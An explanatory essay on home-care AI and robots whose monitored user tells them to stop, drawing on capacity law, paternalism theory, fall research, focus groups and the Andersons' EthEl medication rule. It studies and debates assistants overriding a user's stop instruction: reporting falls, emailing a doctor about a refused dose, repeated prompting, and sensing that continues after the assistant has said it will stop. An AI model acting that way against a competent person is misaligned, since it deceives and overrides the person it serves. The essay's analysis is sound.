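# When a monitored person tells a home-care AI to stop checking on them

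## What a stop instruction asks for, and what is at stake

Home monitoring is the use of devices and services to check whether an older or frail person is safe at home. The familiar version is a pendant with a button that connects the wearer to a call centre. Companies now also sell wall-mounted radar units that detect someone lying on the floor, watches that detect falls, microphones with software that sorts household sounds, and talking assistants that remind people to take their pills or ask how they are. Kiplinger's *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home* (2026) cites a report by AARP, the American association for older people, and the National Alliance for Caregiving, which found that 25% of caregivers used remote monitoring, up from 13% in 2020.

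Suppose an 82-year-old woman lives alone, and an assistant on her kitchen counter asks her three times a day whether she is all right. One afternoon she tells it to stop. This is a stop instruction, a monitored person's request for the checking to end, but she could mean several things by "stop".

The monitored person may be sick of being asked how she feels, in which case she wants to end contact. Each question is a check-in, a scheduled prompt that she is expected to answer. Without check-ins, her family loses her own account of how she feels and the warning that a missed answer gives, though any sensors in the flat keep working. The sensible response is to stop asking, and perhaps to offer her one question a day at an hour she picks.

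Or she may object to the microphone and want the sensing to end. Ambient monitoring, which means sensing by devices fixed in the home, needs nothing from her, so it is the one source of information that still works if she is unconscious or confused. Switching it off removes that protection even if she still answers questions every morning. She might accept a sensor that is off only in the bedroom or when she has visitors. Anyone who relies on the sensor has to know when it is off, or they will take a lack of alerts as a sign that she is well.

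The last possibility is that she wants to end only the reporting, because she resents that her daughter gets a message whenever she is up at three in the morning, and doesn't mind the question or the microphone. If the reporting stops, the device still holds as much information as before, but nobody who could come to the flat has any of it. The decision is then about who receives which message. She may accept a neighbour in place of her daughter, or agree to reports of falls only.

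*Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Porwal and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes control over what a monitoring system collects from control over who sees it. The researchers surveyed 825 American adults, most of them over 64. About 71% of those who drove were comfortable with their main helper tracking their location while driving, while 58% were comfortable with that helper recording audio in their home to catch early changes in brain health. Plenty of people, then, would refuse one sensing channel (one source of information about them) and accept another. An assistant that treats every "stop" as a refusal of all monitoring will often stop more than the person asked it to.

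### From sensor to responder

A sensor protects a person only if someone responds to its signal. Software first checks whether the signal looks like trouble. Many systems then give the person a short time, called the cancel window, to say that they are fine. If no answer comes, the system alerts someone else, who has to notice the alert, believe it and either go to the home or send another person. Escalation means moving up through these steps, from the person to a chosen contact, to a visit, to emergency services.

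Each link depends on different people. The monitored person wears the pendant or answers the question. Relatives often get the first alert but may be unable to act on it. Rowlands (2026), in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, summarises an article by the journalist Steven Blum, who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away through an audio device made by the company Sensi. Paid carers may not be due until eight the next morning. The provider runs the software and sometimes a call centre. Ambulance crews and police come last, and they have other calls waiting. According to the study protocol *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026), English ambulance services may give a fall without life-threatening symptoms low priority, and waits for such calls have grown.

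The chain can also fail at the first step, when the person doesn't call for help. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. In 38 falls, someone who was alone lay on the floor for over an hour despite having an alarm system installed, and in 37 of these the person did not use it to call for help. People in the same situation did set off their alarms 28 times, and only one or possibly two of them lay there that long. Call centres and wardens responded when they got a signal, but mostly they got none, which is the best argument for sensors that need no button. A later section covers how accurate such sensors are.

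The monitored person is frequently not the one who bought the device. A daughter may choose it, pay for it, hold the password and set the rules for alerts, while her mother lives with it. *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) compared what older women and their adult children thought of location tracking, home motion sensors and web cameras. In slides summarising the results, Berridge (2024) reports that wherever parent and child disagreed, the child favoured the technology. All the children also underestimated how well their parents could understand it. One caregiver quoted in the slides said, "I would love it and my mom would hate it." This was a small interview study of women, so the pattern may not be as uniform in other families. Still, in a dispute, a provider that takes its instructions from the account holder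 will usually be hearing from the person who likes monitoring more.

### Capacity: whether the decision is hers

Families often respond to a stop instruction by saying that the person doesn't know what they are asking for. In England and Wales, the legal test for that claim is capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made.

Section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the starting point. Everyone must assume that an adult has capacity until somebody establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help her do so, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that she cannot decide. Under sections 2 and 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, she lacks capacity for a matter if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of four things:

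- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it, though holding on to it for a short time can be enough
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding, so what a person must understand depends on the kind of stop instruction. To end the kitchen questions, the 82-year-old woman has to understand that her family may take longer to learn that she is ill. To switch off the bathroom sensor, she has to understand that she could fall there and lie undiscovered until someone visits. She might understand the first risk but not the second, and a general finding that she "has dementia" doesn't establish whether she can make either decision.

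A court case from 2012 shows how far the presumption reaches. 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012), a summary by barristers, concerns another woman of 82, known as KK, who had Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down one side. Between January and July 2011 she called her emergency lifeline 1,097 times, about five or six times a day. The calls were an important reason the authorities moved her into a nursing home. She wanted to go back to her bungalow. The independent psychiatrist and all the professionals in the case thought she lacked the capacity to decide. Mr Justice Baker heard her evidence in person and disagreed. He held that calling an emergency service in the night out of a need to talk to somebody did not show that she was unable to choose where to live. KK had told the court that if she fell over and died on the floor, "then I die on the floor". He took this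 as a sign that she had weighed the risk.

He warned of the "protection imperative", the pull that professionals and judges feel towards whichever finding keeps the person safer. He also faulted the local authority for never giving KK full details of the support she could have had at home, because she could not weigh options that no one had described to her. Likewise, an all-or-nothing choice would be a poor test of whether the woman with the kitchen assistant can decide about monitoring. To find out, the family has to put the real alternatives to her, including fewer questions, sending the information to other people, and a sensor in one room only.

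If she does lack capacity for the decision, her objection still matters. Whoever decides for her must act in her best interests, consider her past and present wishes (especially anything relevant she wrote down while she had capacity), and ask whether a less restrictive arrangement would work as well. A carer who acts without her consent is legally protected only if they have taken reasonable steps to find out whether she lacks capacity, and reasonably believe that she does and that the act is in her best interests. A voice assistant that has detected the word "stop" has not met these requirements, so somebody has to go and talk to her. The Act's main Code of Practice, which gives official guidance on how to do that, dates from 2007, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* points out that the government has never updated it.

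### Soft and hard paternalism

An assistant overrides a stop instruction if it keeps checking on the person or alerts someone against that instruction. Most overrides in home care are paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* defines one person as acting paternalistically towards another when he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes it will be good for her. The second condition can be met without her knowledge, so a sensor that stays on after the assistant has said "all right, I'll stop" counts even if she never finds out. The third condition excludes overrides that partly serve whoever makes them, such as when a son keeps the camera running so that he can sleep at night, or a provider keeps it running for fear of a lawsuit. Those overrides need a different justification.

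John Stuart Mill's example of the damaged bridge illustrates the difference between soft and hard paternalism. A man is about to walk across, and no one can warn him because he speaks another language. The soft paternalist holds him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, she lets him go. The hard paternalist believes it is sometimes right to hold him back even then. On the soft view, as Arneson (1998) states it in *Paternalism*, paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary.

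Soft paternalism allows the AI to reply briefly to the woman in the kitchen, "If I stop asking, nobody will hear from you before Thursday. Is that what you want?" It also allows a call to her daughter if she is slurring her words or seems not to know where she is. Once she has understood the consequence and repeated the instruction, soft paternalism no longer justifies checking on her. Continuing to check is hard paternalism, and whoever does it has to argue that her safety outweighs a choice that really is hers.

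The two positions are harder to separate in practice than in the bridge example. Holding a man by the arm takes a minute, but establishing whether a woman with fluctuating confusion meant what she said may take days. If monitoring continues "until we are sure", a soft justification can turn into a hard override without anyone deciding that it should. The soft paternalist therefore needs a time limit and someone responsible for finding out whether she meant it.

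### How much harm a missed emergency does

The classic figures come from *Persons found in their homes helpless or dead* (Gurley et al., 1996), a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Over 12 weeks, San Francisco's paramedics found 367 people helpless or dead at home, in 387 incidents. Their median age was 73. The yearly rate was 3 per 1,000 among people aged 60 to 64 and 27 per 1,000 among those aged 85 and over. Among men aged 85 and over who lived alone, it was 123 per 1,000, or about one in eight.

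Of all these people, 23% were dead when the paramedics arrived and another 5% died in hospital. Among the survivors, 62% could not go back to living independently. Mortality rose with the time spent helpless, from 12% for less than an hour to 67% for more than 72 hours.

The figures show that such emergencies are common among very old people who live alone, and that they often end the independence that many of these people refuse monitoring to protect. The gap between 12% and 67% does not measure how many lives a quick alert would save, because those who lay longest may have been the sickest from the start. A massive stroke, for example, can both kill people and keep them from reaching the telephone. The overall death count also includes people who were already dead when found, some of whom may have died within minutes and then gone unnoticed for days.

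Later research has concentrated on the long lie, usually defined as an hour or more on the floor after a fall. In the Cambridge study, 66 of the 110 participants fell during the year, and 20 of those 66 lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. Long lies were associated with serious injury and later moves into care homes, although Fleming and Brayne note that an injury can cause a long lie as well as result from one. Severe cognitive impairment was the only participant characteristic that predicted a long lie, and it multiplied the odds by about eight (with a wide margin of error, from 2 to 31). This makes any simple rule about stop instructions difficult, because the people most likely to be left on the floor are also the ones whose capacity to refuse monitoring is most open to question.

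The estimates for people over 65 in general are lower, and they differ. The 2026 protocol reports that about one faller in five stays down for over an hour, while *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall* (2022), a review of earlier studies, reports one in eight. The review also observes that injury is seldom the main reason people stay down. Most have trivial wounds but cannot get up, and dehydration, hypothermia, pneumonia and skin damage set in while they wait. If that is right, a good part of the harm comes from the delay, and an alert could prevent it.

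However, the evidence is thin. *Concept of the term long lie* (2023) lists studies that set the threshold for a long lie at anything from 15 minutes to seven hours. The protocol describes the literature as "sparse and outdated" and the link with mortality as inconclusive. Its research team plans to analyse about 115,000 calls to the Yorkshire ambulance service, some 16,000 of them with a documented long lie. The trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Impact of having a long lie after a fall* (2025), still listed the work as ongoing in May 2026. None of these studies compared people who kept their monitoring with people who switched it off, so they can't show how much danger a daily question removes.

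### What unwanted checking costs

Monitoring also causes harms that are harder to count. Berridge and colleagues list the risks that earlier research and expert panels have linked to monitoring in dementia care: people feel "baby sat" or feel that they have no place left to hide in their own home, and carers harass them over what the data seem to show. Monitoring can also make people less safe. The same paper cites an ethnography of people with dementia and their carers in which sensors and fall detectors led the carers to restrict the person's movements and to visit less often, and visitors notice problems better than the devices do.

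In the survey, 94% of respondents said that being able to pause a home technology when they wanted privacy was very or extremely important. The respondents were whiter, better educated and more comfortable with computers than Americans overall, and they were rating hypothetical devices. Even so, with agreement this high, it is unlikely that only a few difficult people want an off switch.

People who have no say over a device can also stop using it. An essay on the site Critical Gerontology lists conflict and discontinued use among the results of designers misreading what older people need. The Cambridge participants described smaller refusals. One didn't wear her pendant: "I just hang it on the back of the chair there." Another was wearing hers when she fell but chose not to press it because she was afraid of being taken to hospital. A third worried about setting off the pull-cord alarms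 in her sheltered flat, which were there to protect her from the consequences of a fall. Her daughter said she often left the kitchen and bathroom lights off in case she pulled the wrong cord, so she was walking about in the dark.

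## Louis, who does not want his falls reported: focus groups in three countries

The European Union funded ACCOMPANY, a research project that adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, for use in older people's homes. The intended users live alone and are growing frail but have no significant cognitive impairment. The robot can fetch and carry, give reminders, keep track of where its user is and summon help after a fall. Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, who worked on the project's ethics, built their research around four short stories of disputes over such a robot, one of which concerns a stop instruction.

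*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) describes Louis, who is 75 and determined to stay in his own home. An accident in his forties weakened one leg, and he now struggles to get out of his chair. His daughters-in-law bring him food, clean and do his laundry. He falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help, but recently he lay on the floor for several hours, cold and unable to reach the toilet, and developed a bladder infection. He spent several days in bed while his daughters-in-law took turns to sit with him. They now want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls. Louis refuses because he can usually get himself up and doesn't want them rushing round every time.

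Louis lets the robot watch him and relies on it to lift him, and objects only to it reporting his falls. His refusal is too broad, because his reason applies to the falls he recovers from but not to the one that made him ill. The family's demand is also too broad, because an alert for every fall would bring someone to the house about fifty times a year, nearly always to find him back in his chair.

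### What the groups would let him decide

The project put the stories to 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Nine were made up of older people, six of informal carers such as relatives and friends, and six of paid carers. Draper and Sorell report 123 participants, while Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) report 122 in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, with one fewer Dutch paid carer. The groups had three to eight members each, spoke in their own languages and used the same list of prompts. Draper and Sorell analysed the English transcripts and a translated sample of the others, and the French and Dutch teams analysed the rest.

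Nobody in these groups had lived with the robot, and the older people in Birmingham had seen only a short video of it. Many participants came from panels that the project had already consulted. Bedaf and colleagues acknowledge that some participants selected themselves and that in some groups a dominant speaker drowned out others. Draper and Sorell wrote the stories to set particular values against each other, which they say almost certainly biased the results. They took no vote and give no counts of who held which view, so a "predominant" opinion here is the researchers' reading of a conversation.

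On most questions the participants sided with the older person. They looked for compromises first, but the older participants tended to think that the person's own wishes should be followed if no compromise worked. One story they discussed was about Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers that would heal better if she moved about. She ignores the robot's prompts to walk and tells her nurse that she is moving more. "If they say no it should be no," said one French participant about her. Bedaf and colleagues, who analysed these discussions, found that people preferred to leave the choice to Marie, even though she might later lose some independence by sitting still.

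Participants were also wary of a robot that could keep asking indefinitely. They accepted persuasion by people, but thought a robot should press its user only for a limited time before giving way. One Birmingham participant objected to the "nagging" and found the recording of Marie's movements "very Big Brother-ish". Many assumed that a person would do the explaining and bargaining.

Louis's falls were the exception. Draper and Sorell report that the predominant feeling in all the groups was that the robot should summon help after a fall, whatever the older person wanted. They had themselves given priority to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices and live by them, so they are less likely to have read their own view into the transcripts. Draper, Sorell and colleagues describe the older people's groups more cautiously in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our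 understanding*. "Some participants" in those groups thought the robot should disregard Louis's wishes if he had lain on the floor for some time, although most seemed to accept that it needed some default safety features. Older people may have been less firm about overriding his wishes than their carers.

The most common compromise was to give Louis time to get up before the robot alerted anyone. He could choose the delay, within narrow limits, and who received the alert, but he could not switch it off. A Dutch paid carer suggested an alarm if he stayed in the same spot for ten minutes. Nobody settled on a threshold, and participants spoke vaguely of the point at which he would come to harm without help. Ten minutes is well short of the hour on the floor that usually defines a long lie, and it would spare Louis the visits he complains about if he and the robot can usually get him up sooner.

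Who receives the alerts can make a difference. In *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) report that participants often wanted Louis's sons to deal with these matters, though his daughters-in-law did the caring. Some in Hertfordshire pointed out that a man who falls in the shower is naked, and thought it would be easier for a son to come and pick him up. A person who refuses alerts to one relative may therefore accept them going to another, or to a call centre.

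The compromise deals with Louis's stated objection, but it still overrides him if he also means what he says about serious falls. For a man with capacity who understands that he could lie there for hours, it is hard paternalism. The participants may not have seen it that way, because Louis chose not to have the robot call for help automatically, but the story leaves open whether he could have told it to phone someone once he was on the floor. If he couldn't, a default alert would probably have given him what he wanted by the second hour, but if he could have and didn't, it would have overruled a decision he was making at the time.

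Some participants found it odd that a robot carer could be there and fail to call anyone. "The day he didn't manage, the robot didn't do anything," a French paid carer complained. People would also blame a human companion who watched Louis lie on the floor all afternoon. But that comparison does not justify a fixed alert, because a companion whom Louis had asked not to call his family could still go back every few minutes, ask whether he had changed his mind and listen to how he answered. Participants also changed the robot's role to suit the question, treating it as a servant when they wanted it to obey and as a kind of nurse when they wanted it to keep him off poker sites. The role alone therefore cannot settle whether he may refuse.

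### The argument for putting autonomy first

Before the focus groups reported, Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, had argued that autonomy should normally prevail over safety and the other aims of a care robot. Their argument rests on a comparison with younger adults:

1. Old people are still adults, and their lives are their own to run.
2. Other adults may make choices that their families dislike. This is true even of a middle-aged man who depends on his daughter for meals and laundry.
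3. To justify treating an older adult differently, one has to find something about being older that makes people less able to lead their own lives.
4. Poor mobility and forgetfulness do not qualify, because younger people with the same problems keep the right to decide. Cognitive impairment could qualify, but many older people do not have it.
5. Isolation and physical decline might look like reasons too, but the technology exists to compensate for them.

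Older people without cognitive impairment therefore keep the right to decide for themselves, which includes making their own mistakes and taking the consequences. Sorell and Draper suggest that it may even have to be the user who decides what counts as an emergency, so a fall need not be one if he thinks he can cope. They therefore prefer alarms that the user sets off himself over alarms that alert outsiders automatically.

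That preference carries a risk. In the Cambridge study, almost nobody who had an alarm installed and lay alone for over an hour used it to call for help. Some of those people had decided against calling, but others may have been unable to reach the button, or too confused to think of it. If an alarm sends help only when its user calls, people who can't call get the same response as people who chose not to.

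Sorell and Draper also argue that safety should not come first, because many accidents do only minor harm, or harm that is unpleasant but survivable. They would let someone choose a week of bruises over staying in a chair or using a walking frame. They concede that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be at 90, but they want a high threshold for "major harm", because otherwise a cautious safety regime could take over most of an older person's life.

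They do allow exceptions when respecting autonomy would threaten the user's life or physical well-being, and they accept that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes. These exceptions don't follow from the comparison with younger adults. If a man of 45 fell every week and once lay on the floor for hours, nobody would install an alarm in his flat against his will, so the comparison, taken strictly, would let Louis turn the alert off.

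A possible justification comes from a more extreme case that Sorell and Draper discuss, in which a user orders a lifting robot to drop him from a balcony. They say the robot should not comply, because it normally could not tell whether the request was competent and autonomous. Similarly, a robot may be unable to tell whether a silent man on the floor is resting or has had a stroke. This uncertainty is a good reason for an alert when Louis doesn't answer or his answers make no sense, but a much weaker one when he says clearly that his leg has given way, that he will try again after a rest and that he wants nobody to call his son.

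Their second reason is that death and sudden medical emergencies disrupt the exercise of autonomy itself. But this reasoning would also count against letting a competent adult climb mountains, which can end a person's capacity to choose, and most people would let that adult climb.

Louis's bladder infection and several days in bed could well count as "tolerable and survivable" harm, in which case he could go on refusing under the 2014 framework. The focus groups were stricter, and in 2016 Draper and Sorell concluded that safety "may perhaps be more significant" than they had supposed. The groups' discomfort is useful evidence of what people would accept from a machine in the home, but it doesn't show which premise of the argument is false. A widely shared intuition about frail people may come from a habit of overprotecting them. Draper and Sorell remark that some of the concerns were highly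 paternalistic and may reflect general attitudes to older people.

### The daughters-in-law

Louis's long lie also affected his daughters-in-law, who spent days looking after him. An earlier alert might have saved them much of that work. A Birmingham participant thought that because they did so much for him, there was "a bit of a quid pro quo". Jenkins and Draper agree that carers' interests count and that an older person's interests should sometimes give way to them. Unlike most reasons for overriding a stop instruction, this one isn't paternalistic, because it concerns harm to other people.

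Sorell and Draper considered this objection in 2014. They wrote that perhaps a framework should give less weight to a person's autonomy the more his care restricts the choices of others, and allow more monitoring and more reports to carers. They were not persuaded, because their robot was for people with only moderate physical disability. In their view, the conflict between autonomy and high dependence therefore did not arise, and carers would generally bear the burden of proof. Louis's case somewhat weakens that reply, because he is the sort of user they had in mind and a single fall still disrupted his relatives' week.

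In 2016 they gave carers' interests more weight. They argued that someone who depends on others' good will has a reason not to make unnecessary demands on them, and that carers' interests should play some part in the negotiations before a robot arrives. They also suggested that a welfare state might reasonably ask, or even require, people to limit their demands on its services. But participants thought carers' interests were relevant only if they directly related to the care. Most did not think that relatives who wanted to protect their inheritance could stop Louis from playing poker.

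The immediate alert his family wants would add about fifty journeys a year to their work, so the burden of care is a better argument for the delayed alert. It also supports a remedy that doesn't override Louis's wishes. His daughters-in-law are free to say that they will no longer nurse him through illnesses that an alert could have prevented, or that somebody else must do it. That may be harsh, but it lets them decide how to spend their time without taking the decision about the robot away from Louis.

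Relatives may also want alerts just so that they can stop worrying. *It Is Always on Your Mind*, a study of a mobile fall detector, found that carers wanted such devices for reassurance, but that this could reduce older people's privacy and make them seem more vulnerable. Worry is a burden, but it is a weaker ground for overriding someone than days of unpaid nursing. Carers also do not always want more monitoring than the person does. In *Misalignments of values and preferences*, older people liked technology that calls a carer after a fall, while professional carers questioned the need to monitor people at an advanced age.

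What relatives learn from an alert can lead them to interfere in other parts of the user's life. Draper and Sorell (2013), in *Telecare, remote monitoring and care*, warn that home monitoring may increase the flow of information from users to carers and produce "function-creep" that undermines the user's independence. They also discuss the ethical difficulties when older people disable fall-detection equipment. A user who does this may be trying to stop a report about one fall from becoming an argument about how he lives, though it looks reckless to carers. Louis has met similar interference without any alert. His daughters-in-law found out about his online poker while they were nursing him. They now want the site blocked, and they have taken away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame.

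### Whether accepting the robot binds him

Some participants answered Louis's objection simply by saying that he had agreed to have the robot. In the discussion of Marie, an older Dutch participant said, "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," and so you have to accept what it does. A French participant compared ignoring the robot to visiting a doctor and then not taking the medicine. On this view, a person who accepts the terms at installation has already consented to being overridden later.

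Draper and Sorell think it reasonable to hold users to such an agreement on certain conditions. The provider must tell the person what the robot can do, consult him about which functions would be useful and explain how he can refuse or withdraw co-operation. He should normally be able to veto the sharing of data with particular people. They also propose a trial period with the robot, and perhaps one without it, so that he understands his options. If he repeatedly breaks the terms, the provider interviews him, shows him the evidence and discusses whether to take the robot away.

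The last step limits what the agreement can justify. Draper and colleagues apply the norms of healthcare, under which a patient must have the chance to withdraw consent, and conclude that neither the robot nor anyone else should compel an unwilling user to co-operate. The provider may take the robot back. The same applies to a doctor, whose patient may waste the appointment by stopping his pills but can't be forced to take them (the next section deals with refused medication). So if Louis withdraws his agreement to the alerts, his earlier signature might allow the provider to make keeping the robot conditional on accepting them, but it would not allow the robot to go on sending them. A later section covers the law on withdrawing consent.

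Even a rule of "alerts or no robot" could defeat its purpose, because the robot helps Louis off the floor and without it he would probably have more long lies. Draper and colleagues discuss the problem of bundling in relation to exercise prompts, and suggest that several simpler devices might give people more choice than one robot that does everything. Louis could then keep the lifting help and refuse the alarm.

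Draper and colleagues defend such conditions by comparing the robot to a car offered with conditions, such as giving the neighbours lifts, which someone can autonomously accept in order to have the car. But people do not usually face losing their home if they turn down a car. An older participant in Hertfordshire saw this problem. She thought Marie should pay some attention to the robot, but she assumed nobody had told Marie to accept it or go into care. Others proposed giving users that choice. An informal carer in Hertfordshire wanted users to sign that they were accepting the robot "instead of going into a care home". A paid carer there would have told Louis that alerts were "the bare minimum", without which the carers could no longer support him at home.

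Such a statement might be an honest warning. If the carers cannot look after him safely without alerts, he needs to know that, and he may sensibly agree. It becomes coercive if they could manage without alerts, or could offer him something else, but use the prospect of a care home to get his signature. Mort, Roberts and Callen (2013) argue more generally that home monitoring can coerce older people unless those who provide it recognise and respect non-use and even "misuse". A choice made under this kind of pressure can still give the provider valid permission to start, but it is a poor reason to hold Louis to the terms a year later, when he may have found another carer or a different alarm. *Ethical implications of home telecare for older people*, which draws on fieldwork in four European countries, criticises the tendency to treat installation as a one-off event, and relying on a signature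 from installation day has the same weakness.

The Ulysses contract is a stronger form of advance agreement. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without going to them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells the crew to ignore him if he begs for release. In the standard modern example, from psychiatry, a woman with bipolar disorder asks her doctors while she is well to treat her in her next manic episode, even if she refuses at the time. The contract has moral force because she expects illness to distort her later refusal, and because she chose the terms for her own purposes.

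Neither is true of Louis when he asks from his chair, on an ordinary afternoon, for the alerts to stop. He has capacity, as he did when he signed. He may also know more now, because he has lived with relatives coming to the door after every stumble. He has changed his mind, and his earlier decision has no special authority over the new one.

After two hours on a cold floor, though, Louis may be confused, or so embarrassed that he tells the robot he is fine when he isn't. If he knows he might do this, he could instruct it in advance to call his son after twenty minutes, whatever he says at the time. The instruction would bind him for the length of one fall, and he could cancel it the next morning. He should also specify which later refusals it covers. Someone who refuses help because they fear hospital, like the Cambridge woman who didn't press her pendant, isn't necessarily confused. An advance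 instruction should override that refusal only if the person foresaw it and wanted to be overruled.

Jenkins and Draper come close to this reasoning when they conclude that older people's autonomy can be limited in the short term to protect it in the longer term. The premise is plausible, since most survivors in the San Francisco study lost their independence. But Ulysses made that trade for himself, and a provider or daughter-in-law who makes it for Louis also needs to show that they have the right to do so.

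The stories in the ACCOMPANY studies concern people of sound mind, so they leave out the hardest version of this case. Suppose that Louis accepts the alerts at 75, develops dementia, and at 80 becomes distressed whenever the robot reports a fall. His agreement is good evidence of what he wanted when he could weigh the risks, but he may no longer remember giving it. Under English law, whoever decides for him must consider both his past and his present wishes. The law does not rank them, so the robot cannot settle the matter by checking his earlier consent.

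## A robot that weighs a refusal: the Andersons' medication reminder

When someone refuses a dose, a robot that reminds people to take their medicine can accept the refusal, remind them again later or tell somebody. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote a program called EthEl that chooses between these three options by scoring each one against a set of moral duties. They later put EthEl's rule into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, describes how Nao walks up to a patient, brings the medicine, talks with her and, if necessary, emails an overseer, usually a doctor.

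The Andersons wanted the robot to follow a general principle rather than a fixed rule, such as emailing the doctor after three refusals. This was partly because no programmer can foresee every situation, and partly so that the robot could justify its actions, since someone whose refusal a machine has overridden can reasonably ask for an explanation.

### Duties, scores and training cases

The Andersons started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger duty outweighs it. People should keep their promises, for example, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty should take priority in a given case, and the Andersons wanted a computer to find a rule for deciding.

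The Andersons used three duties from medical ethics: prevent harm, do good and respect autonomy. Each action gets a whole number from −2 to +2 for each duty, listed in that order. A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means it violates it. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, illustrate the scoring with a patient who refuses a drug that would make her slightly more comfortable and that she can skip without harm. Notifying the overseer scores (0, 1, −2), and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). The Andersons' answer in this case is not to notify the overseer.

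The training cases concerned a doctor or nurse rather than a robot. In each case, the doctor or nurse has recommended a treatment to a competent adult, who has refused it, and must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. With three duties and five possible scores, the Andersons counted 18 distinct cases in which one action is preferable to the other. They gave the computer four of these with the right answers, and the same four with the answers reversed as examples of mistakes. The right answers came from a discussion by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the Andersons assumed that other bioethicists would agree with it.

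The computer then used inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. It began with the rule that any action is preferable to any other, which accepts every ranking, right or wrong. It added conditions until the rule accepted the four right rankings and rejected the four reversed ones. As Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, the program subtracts one action's scores from the other's, duty by duty, and the rule sets a minimum for each difference. The rule can contain several sets of minimums, and an action ranks higher if it meets all the minimums in any one set. With more than two actions, the program compares them in pairs and sorts them.

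Under the rule it learned, a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would violate the duty to prevent harm even slightly, or severely violate the duty to do good. The rule also gave the right answer in the other 14 cases. Because the Andersons described those cases with the same three numbers and judged them by the same body of opinion, this result shows that four examples were enough to reproduce a consistent view, but it gives no independent reason to think the view is correct.

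### One refused dose, hour by hour

To use the rule, EthEl needs five facts from the overseer: when the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm takes to develop, the most good the dose could do, and how long that benefit takes to disappear. It uses these to calculate how the scores change over time.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a philosophical critique of EthEl, retells an example from *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) about a patient it calls Edith. An hour after her dose is due, the delay is still harmless. Reminding her scores (0, 0, −1), because it is slightly disrespectful and achieves nothing. Not reminding her scores (0, 0, 2), so EthEl stays quiet. As the danger grows, the scores for reminding her rise to (1, 1, −1) and then (2, 2, −1), and EthEl reminds her.

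If Edith ignores the reminder, EthEl makes the same comparison to decide whether to notify the overseer. The table below shows an example using Hooker and Kim's autonomy scores. It assumes that the dose is due at noon and that the harm and lost benefit from missing it grow steadily, reaching their maximums at 4 pm. EthEl raises the scores for notifying and lowers those for waiting.

| Time | Notify | Wait | Notify minus wait |
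|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | (0, 0, −2) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −4) |
| 2 pm | (1, 1, −2) | (−1, −1, 2) | (2, 2, −4) |
| 4 pm | (2, 2, −2) | (−2, −2, 2) | (4, 4, −4) |

At noon, a message to the doctor would achieve nothing, so EthEl waits. By 2 pm, waiting violates the duty to prevent harm, and the rule as *Robot Be Good* states it ranks notifying above waiting. With the drug that only adds comfort, the harm score stays at 0 and the benefit score never exceeds 1, so EthEl would never notify anyone.

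Unlike the Andersons' rule, the critique's method adds up each action's three scores and picks the one with the higher total. At 2 pm both totals are zero, so adding would produce a tie when the Andersons' rule already favours notifying. Adding also lets a large enough benefit make up for any loss of autonomy, which separate minimums can prevent.

### Whether the rule protects a competent refusal

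The rule the Andersons published in 2007 is soft paternalism, because it applies only if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous. Their 2010 version in Scientific American drops this condition, which makes it hard paternalism. Under the later rule, the robot must challenge the decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare, even though the Andersons assume the patient is a competent adult. If Edith understands the danger and has repeated her refusal, the robot leaves her alone at 4 pm under the 2007 rule but emails her doctor at 2 pm under the 2010 rule.

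A robot could not apply the 2007 rule using only the overseer's five facts, because they all concern the medicine rather than Edith's understanding. Someone would have to assess her capacity, enter the result, and update it if she became confused. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* interprets EthEl as never overriding a fully autonomous patient. It objects to that policy and proposes a utilitarian program that would override such a patient on the rare occasions when her welfare required it.

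The Andersons also treated notifying the overseer as equivalent to trying again. The two are very different when a patient has told the robot to stop. If a nurse tries again, the patient can still say no, but a robot that emails her doctor has brought in a third person, which may be what she objects to, as it was for Louis. None of the training cases covered whether to tell somebody else, so the computer decided when to report a patient using a rule it had learned from cases about when to keep persuading one.

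A later version of the robot can warn the patient after reminding them and before notifying someone else. In their slides on the robot, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz score six actions against seven duties. In their example, reminding does not reduce the patient's autonomy, while warning scores −1 and notifying scores −2. A warning gives Edith a chance to take the pill or explain herself before anyone else hears about it.

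### The same method for a refused check-in

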